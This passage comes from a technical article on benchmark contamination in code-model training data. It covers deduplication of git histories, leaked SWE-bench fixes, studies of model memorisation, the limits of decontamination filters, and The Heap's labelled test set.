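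| | Random sample | Mature repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 19 | 89 |
| After near-deduplication, threshold 0.9 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| After near-deduplication, threshold 0.85 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| After near-deduplication, threshold 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Same, keeping the newest version | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Current versions retained, first file in the input kept | 52% | 40% |
| Current versions retained, newest version kept | 94% | 94% |

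At a threshold of 0.7, the script removed 89% of the text in the typical random repository's history and 98% in the typical mature one. What remains is still twice the current code, partly because a large rewrite splits a file's versions into separate groups. Deleted files probably add to it as well. (The deduplication figures for mature repositories cover only 10 of the 25. Chopra left out four of the largest histories, including Django's, because they would have taken too long to process.)

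Chains of matches matter most in git histories. Suppose a file has 1,000 shingles and each edit replaces a different 50 of them. Two successive versions share 950 of 1,050 shingles, a similarity of 0.90. Versions ten edits apart share only 500 of 1,500, or 0.33, but they end up in the same group because each version matches the next. The version that the script keeps may therefore be quite different from the current one.

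### Which version stays

BigCode's script keeps whichever file in a group comes first in the input. Chopra sorted the input by hash, which is unrelated to age, so the choice was effectively random. The current version survived for only 52% of files in the random sample and 40% in the mature set. In the other cases, the script kept an older version or a similar file from elsewhere in the repository.

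Keeping the newest member of each group raised the share to 94% in both sets and added only 0.1 to 0.2 times the amount of current code. The remaining 6% of files probably have a more recently edited near-copy elsewhere in the repository. A developer can apply this rule by sorting the files newest first before running the same script, which requires only the date of each version.

Chopra reports that datatrove, Hugging Face's widely used library for processing training data, also keeps an arbitrary member of each group. The Stack v2's keep rule would usually favour the newest version, because versions from one repository have the same number of stars and forks, and the rule breaks ties by date. But The Stack v2 has only one revision of each repository, so the rule was never used to choose between versions.

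Chopra did not train models to test whether newer versions of a file are better training data. The argument for using the newer ones is that they contain later bug fixes and match current libraries, which seems reasonable for a model that has to write code today.

### Outdated files in The Stack v2

A snapshot corpus can also contain old versions of files. If someone copies a library into their repository and never updates the copy, the latest version of the repository still contains the old library code.

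In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) measured how common outdated files are in The Stack v2. They looked up 583 million of its files in World of Code, a research archive of version histories from nearly all public repositories. They counted a file as outdated if a commit in any of those repositories had replaced that exact content with a newer version.

By this measure, 17.3% of the files were outdated. Of those, 17.3% (the same figure by coincidence) had a newer version from a commit whose message contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error". In a check of 20 such commits, three were not clearly bug fixes. Half of the updates dated from June 2020 or earlier, years before BigCode released the dataset.

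In a smaller training version of The Stack v2, with 87 million files, 10.2% were outdated, and 14.4% of those had a newer version from a bug-fix commit, so about 1.3 million files likely had a fix available. Nearly 20,000 files had a later version that fixed a publicly listed security flaw. Jahanshahi and Mockus credit deduplication with the lower percentages than in the full version, but the smaller version was also filtered for quality and limited to 17 languages, which may explain the difference.

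A newer version isn't always an improvement. It may come from a project that adapted the file for its own purposes, and some updates introduce bugs. The study did not test whether a model trained on outdated files writes worse code.

### SWE-bench fixes in later versions

Keeping the newest version of each file helps most users of a corpus, but it becomes a problem when that version contains the answer to a benchmark question.

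SWE-bench takes its 2,294 tasks from the histories of 12 open-source Python repositories. Each task gives the model a bug report or request and the repository as it stood before the fix, and a solution counts only if it passes the project's tests (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers checked for OpenAI.

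SWE-bench's answers were on GitHub from the start, whereas HumanEval's get into training data only if someone posts them. A current copy of Django contains every Django fix in the benchmark that later developers have not rewritten, and a corpus of Git histories contains the same fixes many times over.

Chopra counted how many later versions of the changed files contained each fix. A version counted if it had at least 90% of the fix's added lines word for word, ignoring lines of fewer than 12 characters. The median fix appeared in 18 later versions, not counting the fixed files themselves. Including branches other than the main one raised the median to 24.

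The median number of later versions containing a fix ranged from 10 in Django and Astropy to 44 in Matplotlib. Almost two-thirds of fixes appeared in ten or more later versions. The count is less reliable for the 23% of fixes with only one or two qualifying lines, because so few lines are more likely to occur by chance. In 9.1% of those cases, the lines were already there before the fix.

### Following one fix

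One of the tasks comes from Django's login code. The old code queried the database even when the username was missing. The fix adds two lines:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

Suppose the file has 20 versions, and the fix arrives in version 8. (The numbers are invented, but 12 later versions is the median for a single file in Chopra's study.) Suppose also that someone rewrote most of the file between versions 5 and 6. Near-deduplication then forms two groups, versions 1 to 5 and versions 6 to 20.

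| Treatment of the 20 versions | Versions left | Fix still there? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only the file identical to the fixed one | 1–7 and 9–20 | yes, 12 times |
| Near-deduplication, keeping the newest | 5 and 20 | yes, once |
| Near-deduplication, then decontamination | 5 | no |
| Decontamination, then near-deduplication | 5 and 7 | no |

If the script keeps a random version instead of the newest, that version will probably also contain the fix, because 13 of the 15 versions in the second group do.

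Decontamination removes the fix in either order, but the order affects which other versions remain. If near-deduplication runs first, the newest version is the only one left in its group. Decontamination then deletes it, which leaves version 5, from before the rewrite. If decontamination runs first, it deletes versions 8 to 20, and near-deduplication can then keep version 7, the last one before the fix. Keeping version 7 doesn't reveal the answer, because the benchmark gives the model roughly that version.

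Running decontamination after deduplication takes less compute, because the filter searches only about twice the volume of the current code instead of 19 or 89 times, but running it first preserves more useful code. Chopra inferred both effects from the keep rule and did not run a benchmark filter in either position or trace the fixes through the script's groups.

A fix this short can be hard to search for. Only the first of the two added lines is long enough for Chopra's count, and other login code may well contain the same check. A filter that deletes every file with that line would remove some unrelated code, and one that requires a longer match might miss the fix.

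Edit corpora need the same search, because deleting the commit that made the fix leaves the fixed lines as unchanged context in later edits to the same part of the file.

Some developers of training sets for coding agents leave out the 12 SWE-bench repositories, or use only commits that predate the benchmark's tasks. Leaving out repositories by name does not remove their forks and vendored copies, which Chopra did not count. A date cutoff excludes the fixes, but also all later code.

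Chopra did not train any models or measure effects on benchmark scores. Repeated text is generally easier to memorise, but the study can't show whether a model trained on 18 file versions that contain a fix does better on SWE-bench than a model trained on only one.

### What models recall from SWE-bench

Other researchers have tested finished models for signs that they memorized the benchmark. The developers of those models have not published their training data, so the researchers can't relate what a model memorized to the number of versions of a file in its corpus.

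*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the name of a repository and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. Finding the right place to edit is a large part of resolving an issue, and the models tested in *SWE-bench* (2023) often failed at it even when they were shown code.

The table shows the range of accuracy across the ten models. The last column excludes issues that mention a file path or an import statement, since either can reveal the answer.

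| Source of the issues | All issues | No path or import mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 50–70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 50–65% |
| Newer issues from the same repositories | 43–59% | 31–50% |
| Other popular Python repositories | 46–56% | 31–47% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember both individual tasks and the 12 repositories in general. The figures support the first conclusion better than the second. On newer issues from the same repositories, the models did about as well as on other popular projects, so their advantage seems to be limited mostly to the older tasks. (The ranges here come from the paper's charts. Its text gives 50–68% for the newer issues, which doesn't match.)

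In another test, the team showed eight models the code just before each fix and asked them to continue. The models exactly reproduced at least one changed block in 11.7% to 31.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The team did not run this test on unfamiliar code, so it's unclear how many matches were short lines that a model could have guessed.

OpenAI found more direct evidence. When another model prompted GPT-5.2 with the ID of the Django login task and part of its description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the two added lines exactly. Models from Anthropic and Google also recalled the fixes for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026.

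Some of this knowledge may come from text other than code. On another Django task, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added it around version 4.1, which is also in the release notes. Removing every copy of the fix from a code corpus would not remove the release notes.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether familiarity with a repository raises a model's scores. They disguised the repositories by renaming files, classes and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting some code without changing what it does. For example, Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. They also reworded the issues.

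The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points for the three models tested on all 500 tasks. It fell by 14.4 points for a fourth model, but the team tested that one only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming had by far the largest effect, lowering the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points by itself. Rewording the issues lowered them by two points at most.

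Unfamiliar names could simply make the code harder to understand. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. It solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise. That supports the familiarity explanation, but 17.27% is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise cost the same model about a quarter of its successes. A similar loss here would have been only four or five tasks, so chance could have hidden it.

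If familiar names help, removing the fixes from a history corpus would leave much of that advantage, because the remaining versions still contain the names of the project's files, classes and functions.

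## Benchmark problems that remain after deduplication

Near-deduplication leaves benchmark problems in a corpus because it compares training files only with one another and keeps at least one copy. It also compares whole files, so it misses a short solution inside a long file. The Jaccard similarity between a 50-token solution and a 2,000-token file containing it is about 50/2,000, or 0.025. Two otherwise unrelated files of this length that both contain the solution have a similarity of 50/3,950, or 0.013, so near-deduplication keeps both. A threshold low enough to catch them would also match many files that share only a few stock phrases.

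Decontamination filters search for pieces of benchmark text anywhere in a file. How many copies they miss depends on how much the copies differ from the original.

### Searching inside files

In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two public datasets for the official solutions to HumanEval's 164 problems and MBPP's 500 test problems. One dataset was 60 GB of the Python code used to train StarCoderBase. The other was the 95 GB of GitHub code in The Pile, a large mixed collection of text.

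The search had two stages:

1. A program moved a window the length of the solution along each file, one character at a time, and scored the similarity by edit distance on a scale from 0 to 100. It kept the 500 closest matches for each problem.
2. Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses, compared those matches with the solution. It converts each program into a syntax tree, which represents the structure of the code without its variable names or spacing, and measures how much the trees overlap.

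Each pair's final score was the higher of its edit-distance and syntax-tree scores. One file contained a commented-out copy of an MBPP solution, which scored 91 by edit distance but 0 by syntax tree because Dolos, the tool that compares syntax trees, ignores comments. Another MBPP solution, which checks whether a list has repeated items, had the same structure as a function called `is_simple` that checks a graph. That pair scored 79 by edit distance and 93 by syntax tree.

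Searching just The Stack's Python files for MBPP would have taken an estimated 520,000 hours of processor time, so Dolos compared only the 500 matches from the first stage. A copy with many changed names could be left out of those 500 and go undetected.

Riddell and colleagues counted a problem as seen if its best match scored 100. By this measure, StarCoderBase's data contained solutions to 20.8% of the MBPP problems and 18.9% of the HumanEval problems, although its developers had already removed files with exact benchmark text. The figures for The Pile were 3.6% and 12.2%. Even a tiny difference can cause an exact search to miss a match. For example, MBPP's function for the smaller of two numbers begins "def minimum(a,b)", while the match in The Stack has a space after the comma.

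The models did much better on problems that were in their training data. The table gives the percentage solved, with the number of problems in brackets. CodeGen-NL is a Salesforce model trained on The Pile.

| Model and benchmark | Seen | Not seen |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase (15.5 billion parameters), MBPP | 71.2 (104) | 33.8 (396) |
| StarCoderBase (15.5 billion), HumanEval | 64.5 (31) | 22.6 (133) |
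| CodeGen-NL (16 billion), HumanEval | 60.0 (20) | 8.3 (144) |

Leaving out the seen problems lowers StarCoderBase's overall score from 41.6% to 33.8% on MBPP and from 30.5% to 22.6% on HumanEval.

Not every match was a copy. Dolos gave a perfect score to "return (n % 10)" and "return (b << 1)", although the first finds the last digit of a number and the second doubles a number. HumanEval's official solutions also omit the line that names the function, so the solution for adding two numbers is just "return x + y", which many programmers have written without reading HumanEval. The search could also have missed copies, because it looked for only one solution per problem and covered only part of the training data. The true counts could therefore be higher or lower.

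A model can still fail a problem whose solution was in its training data. The Stack had at least ten matches for an MBPP function that adds n, n−2, n−4 and so on, but StarCoderBase wrote a loop that added every number below n.

### Are the seen problems easier?

The main objection to comparing scores on seen and unseen problems is that the seen problems may be easier. A function like "return x + y" is likely to appear in any large collection of code and is easy to write, so a model could do better on seen problems without having memorised anything.

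Riddell and colleagues tested whether the MBPP problems found in StarCoderBase's training data were simply easier than the rest. Of those 104 problems, only two were also in The Pile, on which CodeGen-NL was trained. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of the 104, compared with 19.6% of the whole test, which works out to about 22% of the other problems. The 104 problems were therefore harder than average for a model trained on few of their solutions, yet StarCoderBase solved 71% of them. They also found no apparent relationship between the length of an MBPP solution and either its similarity score or StarCoderBase's accuracy.

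This is good evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the MBPP gap. It doesn't prove that the matching solutions caused the gap, because The Stack may also contain more code of the same general kind, which would give StarCoderBase more training relevant to those problems.

The evidence for HumanEval is much weaker. Of the 20 problems with matches in The Pile, 16 also had matches in The Stack, so the two models can't be compared cleanly. StarCoderBase even did better on the 20 problems with matches in The Pile (80%) than on the 31 with matches in its own training data (64.5%). Many of these problems are probably just easy.

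### Training on reworded problems

An experiment can avoid this objection by testing one model on the same problems before and after it trains on them. Yang, Chiang and colleagues did this with HumanEval in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023).

Researchers used a strong language model, such as GPT-4, to rewrite benchmark problems with different names, coding styles and implementations. If a filter still recognised a rewritten problem, they had the model rewrite it again. They also translated the problems into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java. They then fine-tuned Meta's CodeLlama on the rewritten and translated problems and measured its pass@1 on the original benchmark.

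| Further training | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| Original HumanEval problems | 100 | 100 |
| Reworded in Python | 67.7 | 81.1 |
| Translated into C | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| Translated into all five languages | 59.8 | 67.1 |

For comparison, the paper gives GPT-4's score as 67.0. The test problems didn't change, so these gains can't be due to easier problems. Translated solutions can also go undetected, because a search for the text of a Python solution won't find the same program in Java.

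But the fine-tuning data covered the whole benchmark, which is far more exposure than a model would get by accident. In an ordinary corpus, a reworded problem is one file among millions. When the BigCode team retrained its small models in 2022 without the files that contained HumanEval text, scores changed by no more than 1.5 points. Yang and colleagues also had no comparison model trained on similar exercises from outside HumanEval, so some of the gain may come from practice with short programming problems.

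They next compared ways of detecting the rewritten problems:

- An n-gram filter looks for a shared run of words or tokens, in this case ten.
- An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two texts count as a match if their lists are close enough.
- The team's own method uses embeddings to find the closest training examples for each test problem, then asks GPT-4 whether each one is a rewording.

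The test had 100 pairs of matching problems and 100 random pairs for each type of rewriting. The table shows F1, which is lowered by both missed copies and false alarms. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Unchanged | Reworded Python | C | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeLlama embeddings | 0.966 | 0.903 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
| Multi-QA BERT embeddings | 0.985 | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
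| Embeddings, then GPT-4 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.980 |

The zeros for n-grams are partly explained by the rewriting procedure, which was designed to get past such a filter. They show that the filter can fail completely, but the test did not measure how often it misses rewordings that people produce naturally. The test was also fairly easy for GPT-4, because random pairs have little in common. In a real search, GPT-4 has to judge the most similar texts in the corpus.

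The team then applied its method to real datasets and found rewordings of 31 HumanEval problems (18.9%) in a 4 GB sample of The Stack and 26 (15.9%) in a 2.4 GB sample of StarCoder's training data. The percentages are shares of the benchmark, and a search of the full datasets would probably find matches for more problems. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises generated by an OpenAI model, contained rewordings of 21 HumanEval problems.

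One of the CodeAlpaca matches adds the numbers from 1 to n with a loop, while HumanEval's version of the task uses `sum(range(n + 1))`. A textbook author could easily set the same exercise without knowing the benchmark exists, so it's hard to tell whether a match on a problem this simple comes from leakage.

### Different problems with the same solution

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) defined duplicates much more broadly in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They called a training example a semantic duplicate of a test problem if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the test problem, even if the two share no wording.

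Researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for duplicates of problems from MBPP and from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They searched 1% of the data from the main stages of training and all the data from later fine-tuning, about 260 GB in total. For each problem, they used embeddings to find the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets, and a Gemini model checked up to 100 of these for duplicates. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the pairs the first had accepted.

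Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the Codeforces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. These counts are sensitive to judging errors, because a single false match is enough to count a problem. When tested against human labels, the first judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. At that rate, 100 unrelated candidates would produce at least one false match 99% of the time, before the second check. The share of candidates that were duplicates is more informative. It was about 40% for MBPP, far too high for errors of that size to explain.

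The definition also covers much more than copying. In a sample of 1,200 MBPP duplicates that the team sorted by type, only 2.2% repeated the problem nearly word for word, and 19.3% reworded it in the same language. Another 42.9% were different problems with the same algorithm.

One MBPP task, for example, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. Both solutions use Kadane's algorithm, a standard technique. A student could fairly learn it from the second problem and use it on the first.

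Common filters found almost none of these duplicates. The table gives the share of duplicate pairs that each would have removed.

| Filter | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 13 words (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Shared string of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| MinHash at 0.8, combined with 13-token matching | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code embeddings with a similarity of at least 0.8 | not tested | 0.20% |
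| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data, which may have removed some of the easier matches. No text filter could be expected to find two differently worded problems that happen to need the same algorithm.

### What training on semantic duplicates did

In the Codeforces search, easier problems were more likely to have duplicates, which supports the objection about difficulty. To control for difficulty, Spiesberger and colleagues split MBPP at random into halves that should be about equally hard, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half, and tested it on both. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the semantic duplicates by rewording the tasks and writing new Python solutions.

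| Further training | MBPP, half used in training | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts that were not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Exact copies mostly helped with the problems the model had trained on. Semantic duplicates raised scores on the seen and unseen halves of MBPP by similar amounts, 8.7 and 7.2 points. If that result holds, comparing seen and unseen problems, as Riddell and colleagues did, can understate the effect of overlap, because scores on the unseen problems rise too. But each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gain on the unseen half could be partly chance.

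The MBPP results don't fit the paper's title, which refers to gains that extend to the rest of a benchmark but not to related ones, because the HumanEval score also rose by almost 12 points. The model may have become better at short Python problems in general, and the comments explaining each line of code in the new solutions may have helped. The model had already trained on semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem, so even the starting score of 46.4 may have been inflated.

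The team did not fine-tune on Codeforces duplicates, but it ran a more realistic test with MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries. It used four duplicates of each problem per 10,000 training examples, the rate it had estimated for MBPP. After ten passes, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unused half of the benchmark than models fine-tuned without duplicates.

Even at this level, the duplicates were fairly concentrated. They covered 125 mysteries at once, so they made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, while the comparison data had no MuSR mysteries. The experiment does not show how much the same number of programming duplicates would raise a code model's score, especially if they were spread through trillions of tokens.

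### When a filter removes ordinary code

A stricter text filter would catch more altered copies, but it would also delete more files unrelated to the benchmark. *CIDR* (Savenkov, 2026) gives an example from the dataset of the same name, which contains private company code and is sold by the firm Fermatix AI. Before fine-tuning a small model on part of the dataset, the company removed every file that shared at least one run of 13 tokens with a solution from HumanEval, MBPP or their translations into other languages.

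The filter removed 907 of 404,720 files. One MBPP task, translated into PHP, accounted for 380 of them because its solution contains a common way of splitting a list. Ten tasks produced most of the matches. Savenkov concludes that most of the removed files contained generic code, not copied answers. That is plausible because the files came from business software that its owners had never published.

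Thirteen tokens is not much code. If punctuation counts, a Python programmer who starts a nested loop reaches the limit two words into the second line:

```python
for i in range(len(arr)):
    for j
```

The 907 deleted files made up only 0.22% of the data, so it made sense to accept the false matches. False matches are a bigger problem when researchers use the same filter to measure overlap, because counting all 907 files as leaked answers would greatly overstate the leakage.

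*Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) describes a similar case in a benchmark for finding code on a business software platform. In one part of it, 22.8% of the items shared text with the training data under a 13-token rule, but only 2.1% matched on both the question and the code. The exact question matches were all short, generic titles such as "Copy an array".

One remedy is to require a longer match. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) describes decontamination for a model that writes mathematical proofs in the programming language Lean. To avoid matching short, generic theorems, its developers automatically accepted a match on a theorem's formal statement only if it had at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. They found 29 of 2,137 test problems in the training data. On code benchmarks, a minimum length could miss contaminated problems, because many HumanEval and MBPP solutions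 are only a line or two long.

The Reflection Team's rule for Beam deletes a file only if it contains at least 30% of a problem's 13-token runs. One shared idiom does not reach that threshold if the problem is long, but it may if the problem is short.

### What large developers report

Most developers still use text matching. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and the Allen Institute for AI. Every method the reports name compares text, and the matching runs range from 10 to 20 tokens. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions filtering by meaning, and it gives no details. No report describes using MinHash for decontamination. Newer reports often leave the subject out or refer readers to an older one.

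Some developers state the limits of their filters. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), on generating textbooks as training data, describes removing 579 books, about 0.07% of the tokens, because they shared a 13-token run with a benchmark. The paper notes that this search finds only verbatim overlap and cannot rule out paraphrases. It also treats the count as an upper limit on actual leaks of test items, because a partial match was enough to remove a book. That limit can apply only to verbatim leaks, since the search did not detect paraphrases.

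*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search of all the models' training data for runs of eight tokens shared with any of 208 benchmarks. The developers found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any category. They warn that the search will not find paraphrased or translated problems.

The developers removed the matching documents from the training data for only 18 of the 208 benchmarks, the ones whose scores they publish. Anyone who tests the models on one of the other 190 may therefore be using problems that the developers had found in the training data and left there.

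## The Heap: removing the overlap from the test set

After a model has been trained, an evaluator can still compare the test set with the training data and drop the test items that match. This requires no retraining, but the evaluator needs access to the training data or something close to it.

*The Heap* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that only 10% of studies involving language models remove test data that matches the training data.

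### How much pre-training overlap adds to a score

Developers pre-train many code models on a large general dataset, then fine-tune each model on a smaller dataset for one task and test it on held-out items from that dataset. Even if the smaller dataset has no duplicates between its training and test sets, its test items may be in the pre-training data.

*On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen et al., 2024) measured this overlap for CodeSearchNet, a set of 6.4 million code snippets used to pre-train CodeT5 and several other models. The study used Allamanis's tool and thresholds to compare CodeSearchNet with five fine-tuning datasets. CodeSearchNet contained copies of 22.8% of the items in CodeTrans (Java methods with C# translations), 15.0% of those in Python-150 (documented Python functions) and 13.8% of those in TL-CodeSum (documented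 Java methods). The overlap was below 5% for Funcom, a much larger set of documented Java methods, and for BigCloneBench, a set for testing tools that detect copied code.

To see whether the overlap affects scores, the team pre-trained pairs of models on about 129,000 snippets each. Both models in a pair shared 100,000 snippets, but one also trained on 29,000 that matched the fine-tuning datasets, and the other on 29,000 that did not. The models used CodeT5's design for translating and documenting code, and the design of another model, UniXcoder, for searching code. The team then fine-tuned both models identically and tested them only on the overlapping test items.

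The three main fine-tuning methods were full fine-tuning, LoRA and prefix tuning. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. The other two keep the original parameters fixed: LoRA trains small matrices added to them, and prefix tuning trains extra vectors inserted at each layer. The table gives the lead of the model that had already seen the test items. Translation and documentation scores are in BLEU, and search scores measure how high the right function ranks. Both scales run from 0 to 100.

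| Task and dataset | Test items with a copy in CodeSearchNet | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, CodeTrans | 22.4% | 0.14 | 0.96 | 11.25 |
| Documentation, Python-150 | 14.8% | 0.17 | 0.86 | 1.19 |
| Documentation, TL-CodeSum | 13.6% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Search, Python-150 | 14.8% | 0.73 | 1.22 | 1.21 |

The model that had seen the items was ahead in all twelve comparisons, but two of its leads under full fine-tuning were not statistically significant. Hernández López and colleagues suggest that updating every parameter disturbs what the model memorised in pre-training. The 11-point lead is an outlier from prefix tuning, which scored only 70 and 59 on those items, while full fine-tuning scored over 87 with either model.

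The effect on a published score would be smaller, because most test items have no copy. If the other items are unaffected, a lead of 1.25 points on 13.6% of TL-CodeSum raises the overall score by less than 0.2 points. For translation with prefix tuning, the same calculation gives 2.5 points.

These numbers don't transfer directly to large models. The matching snippets made up more than a fifth of the pre-training data, and the models made 20 passes over it. Those snippets also included copies of items used for fine-tuning, so some of the advantage may come from extra training on similar code. The team repeated each fine-tuning run ten times but apparently pre-trained each model only once, so its significance tests don't account for chance differences in pre-training.

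The team also looked for signs of leakage in CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, three published models. Freezing more of a model's layers before fine-tuning preserves more of what it learned in pre-training. As the team froze more layers, the gap between scores on seen and unseen search items widened in all three models. The team's own model, trained without the overlap, showed no such trend, which makes it less likely that the seen items were just easier to handle with frozen layers.

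Hernández López and colleagues recommend removing overlapping items from the test set. Doing this for each new study is a lot of work with a modern corpus of billions of files.

### A test set with labels for each corpus

The Heap, built at Delft University of Technology, does this work in advance. Katzy and colleagues downloaded 733,663 GitHub repositories in 57 programming languages, created up to August 2024. They then removed exact duplicates within the collection, which reduced it from 97 million files to 32.7 million. The number of files per language ranges from 5.2 million for Java to 487 for Starlark.

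All the repositories have copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL). These generally require anyone who redistributes modified code to share it under the same terms, and some extend this to larger programs that include the code. Developers of commercial models have a reason to avoid training on such code, because the models' users might have to publish their own programs.

As well as relying on licences, The Heap compared every file with five public corpora: The Stack, The Stack v2, CodeParrot's data, RedPajama and GitHub Code. It first removed comments and whitespace, so a copy with a different licence notice would still match. It then used hashes to find exact duplicates and MinHash with LSH to find near-duplicates, with signatures of 128 values and a Jaccard threshold of 0.7.

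The Heap uses shingles of seven characters instead of several tokens. With these, the "mean" and "average" functions from the first section have a similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for five-token shingles, so the search can match copies with more small edits than SantaCoder's could. The team also tuned LSH to find more copies and accept more false matches, which suits a test set.

The Heap keeps the matching files and labels them, with one column for exact duplicates and one for near-duplicates of each corpus. The user has to do the filtering. A copy of the lab's instructions on Ecosyste.ms shows how to do this for RedPajama, and the code below does the same for The Stack v2:

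```python
from datasets import load_dataset

heap = load_dataset("AISE-TUDelft/the-heap", "Python", split="train")
clean = heap.filter(
    lambda f: not f["exact_duplicates_stackv2"]
    and not f["near_duplicates_stackv2"]
)
```

This gives a Python test set for StarCoder2. For the original StarCoder, the user would change "stackv2" to "stackv1". The choice affects which files remain. For example, the paper's sample entry, a Lisp file called kernel.lisp, has a copy in The Stack v2 but not in The Stack. To compare the two models fairly, an evaluator should test both on the same files, excluding any that match either corpus.

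### Copyleft files in permissive corpora

Katzy and colleagues do not report what share of The Heap matches each corpus. The closest figures come from *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code* (Popescu, 2025), a thesis by one of The Heap's developers. It describes StackLessV2, a forerunner of The Heap. StackLessV2 contains Java files from about 10,500 repositories under the strictest copyleft licences, and its matching settings were almost the same as The Heap's.

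| StackLessV2 files, after removing generated files and internal copies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate in The Stack v2 | 0.90 million | 30% |
| Near-duplicate in The Stack v2 | 0.80 million | 26% |
| No match | 1.33 million | 44% |

More than half of these files had a copy in a corpus that was supposed to leave out copyleft code. An evaluator who relied on the licences instead of comparing the files would have had a badly contaminated test set.

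The copies can get into The Stack v2 when someone puts a GPL file into a repository with a permissive licence or no licence, since the dataset accepts both. Popescu also points out that for 97% of repositories, BigCode had no licence information from GitHub's activity log and relied on detection software, which can miss unusual licence texts.

Popescu also measured the overlap as a share of each training corpus. Exact copies of strictly copyleft files made up 6.1% of The Stack, 5.5% of RedPajama, 4.8% of GitHub Code and 14.3% of CodeParrot's raw data. GitHub Code had the lowest share even though its builders, unlike those of The Stack and RedPajama, did not filter by licence.

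### What the labels leave out

The labels are most useful for models trained only on the five corpora. StarCoder2 comes close, but its training data also include documentation, Stack Overflow and other text that The Heap does not cover. For a closed model, an evaluator can exclude matches with all five corpora and hope that the private data are similar. This probably removes many of the copies, but the evaluator can't tell how many are left, and the developer may not have excluded copyleft code.

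The team also left out two older corpora, The Pile and CodeClippy, because the programming language of their files was missing or unreliably labeled, and the program can't strip out comments without that information.

The labels also go out of date. Katzy and colleagues planned to add new corpora as they appeared, but the December 2025 revision of their paper still lists the same five. The Stack v3 covers GitHub up to August 2025, a year after The Heap's newest repositories, so anyone using The Heap to test a model trained on The Stack v3 would have to repeat the comparison for that corpus. Developers could also train on The Heap itself, which is public.

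File-level labels miss reworded code and shorter copies, such as one function pasted into a long file. The Heap consists of ordinary source files without tests, so evaluators usually hide part of a file and measure how closely the model reproduces it. Correct code gets a low score under this method if it is written differently from the original.

### Studies that used The Heap

*Data Hound*, a bachelor's thesis by Minkov, examined shorter copies in the form of boilerplate, the set-up code that programmers have to repeat whenever they use certain libraries. The 3-billion-parameter version of StarCoder2 correctly predicted 80% of tokens in Java methods with boilerplate, 72% in other methods from the same files and 68% in files that used none of these libraries.

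Boilerplate is easy to predict, so this gap doesn't prove that the model memorised it. Minkov therefore gave the model 64 tokens from methods with boilerplate and asked for the next 16. The model got all 16 right in 10.8% of cases. Minkov searched The Stack v2 for 50 of these correct answers and found 22 of them word for word. This suggests about 5% of the passages were both in the training data and reproduced exactly, although the model could have guessed some of them.

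Minkov treats this as a leak that file-level matching can't detect. But the thesis's description of its method doesn't mention filtering out the files that The Heap had already labelled as duplicates, so some matches may come from whole duplicated files.

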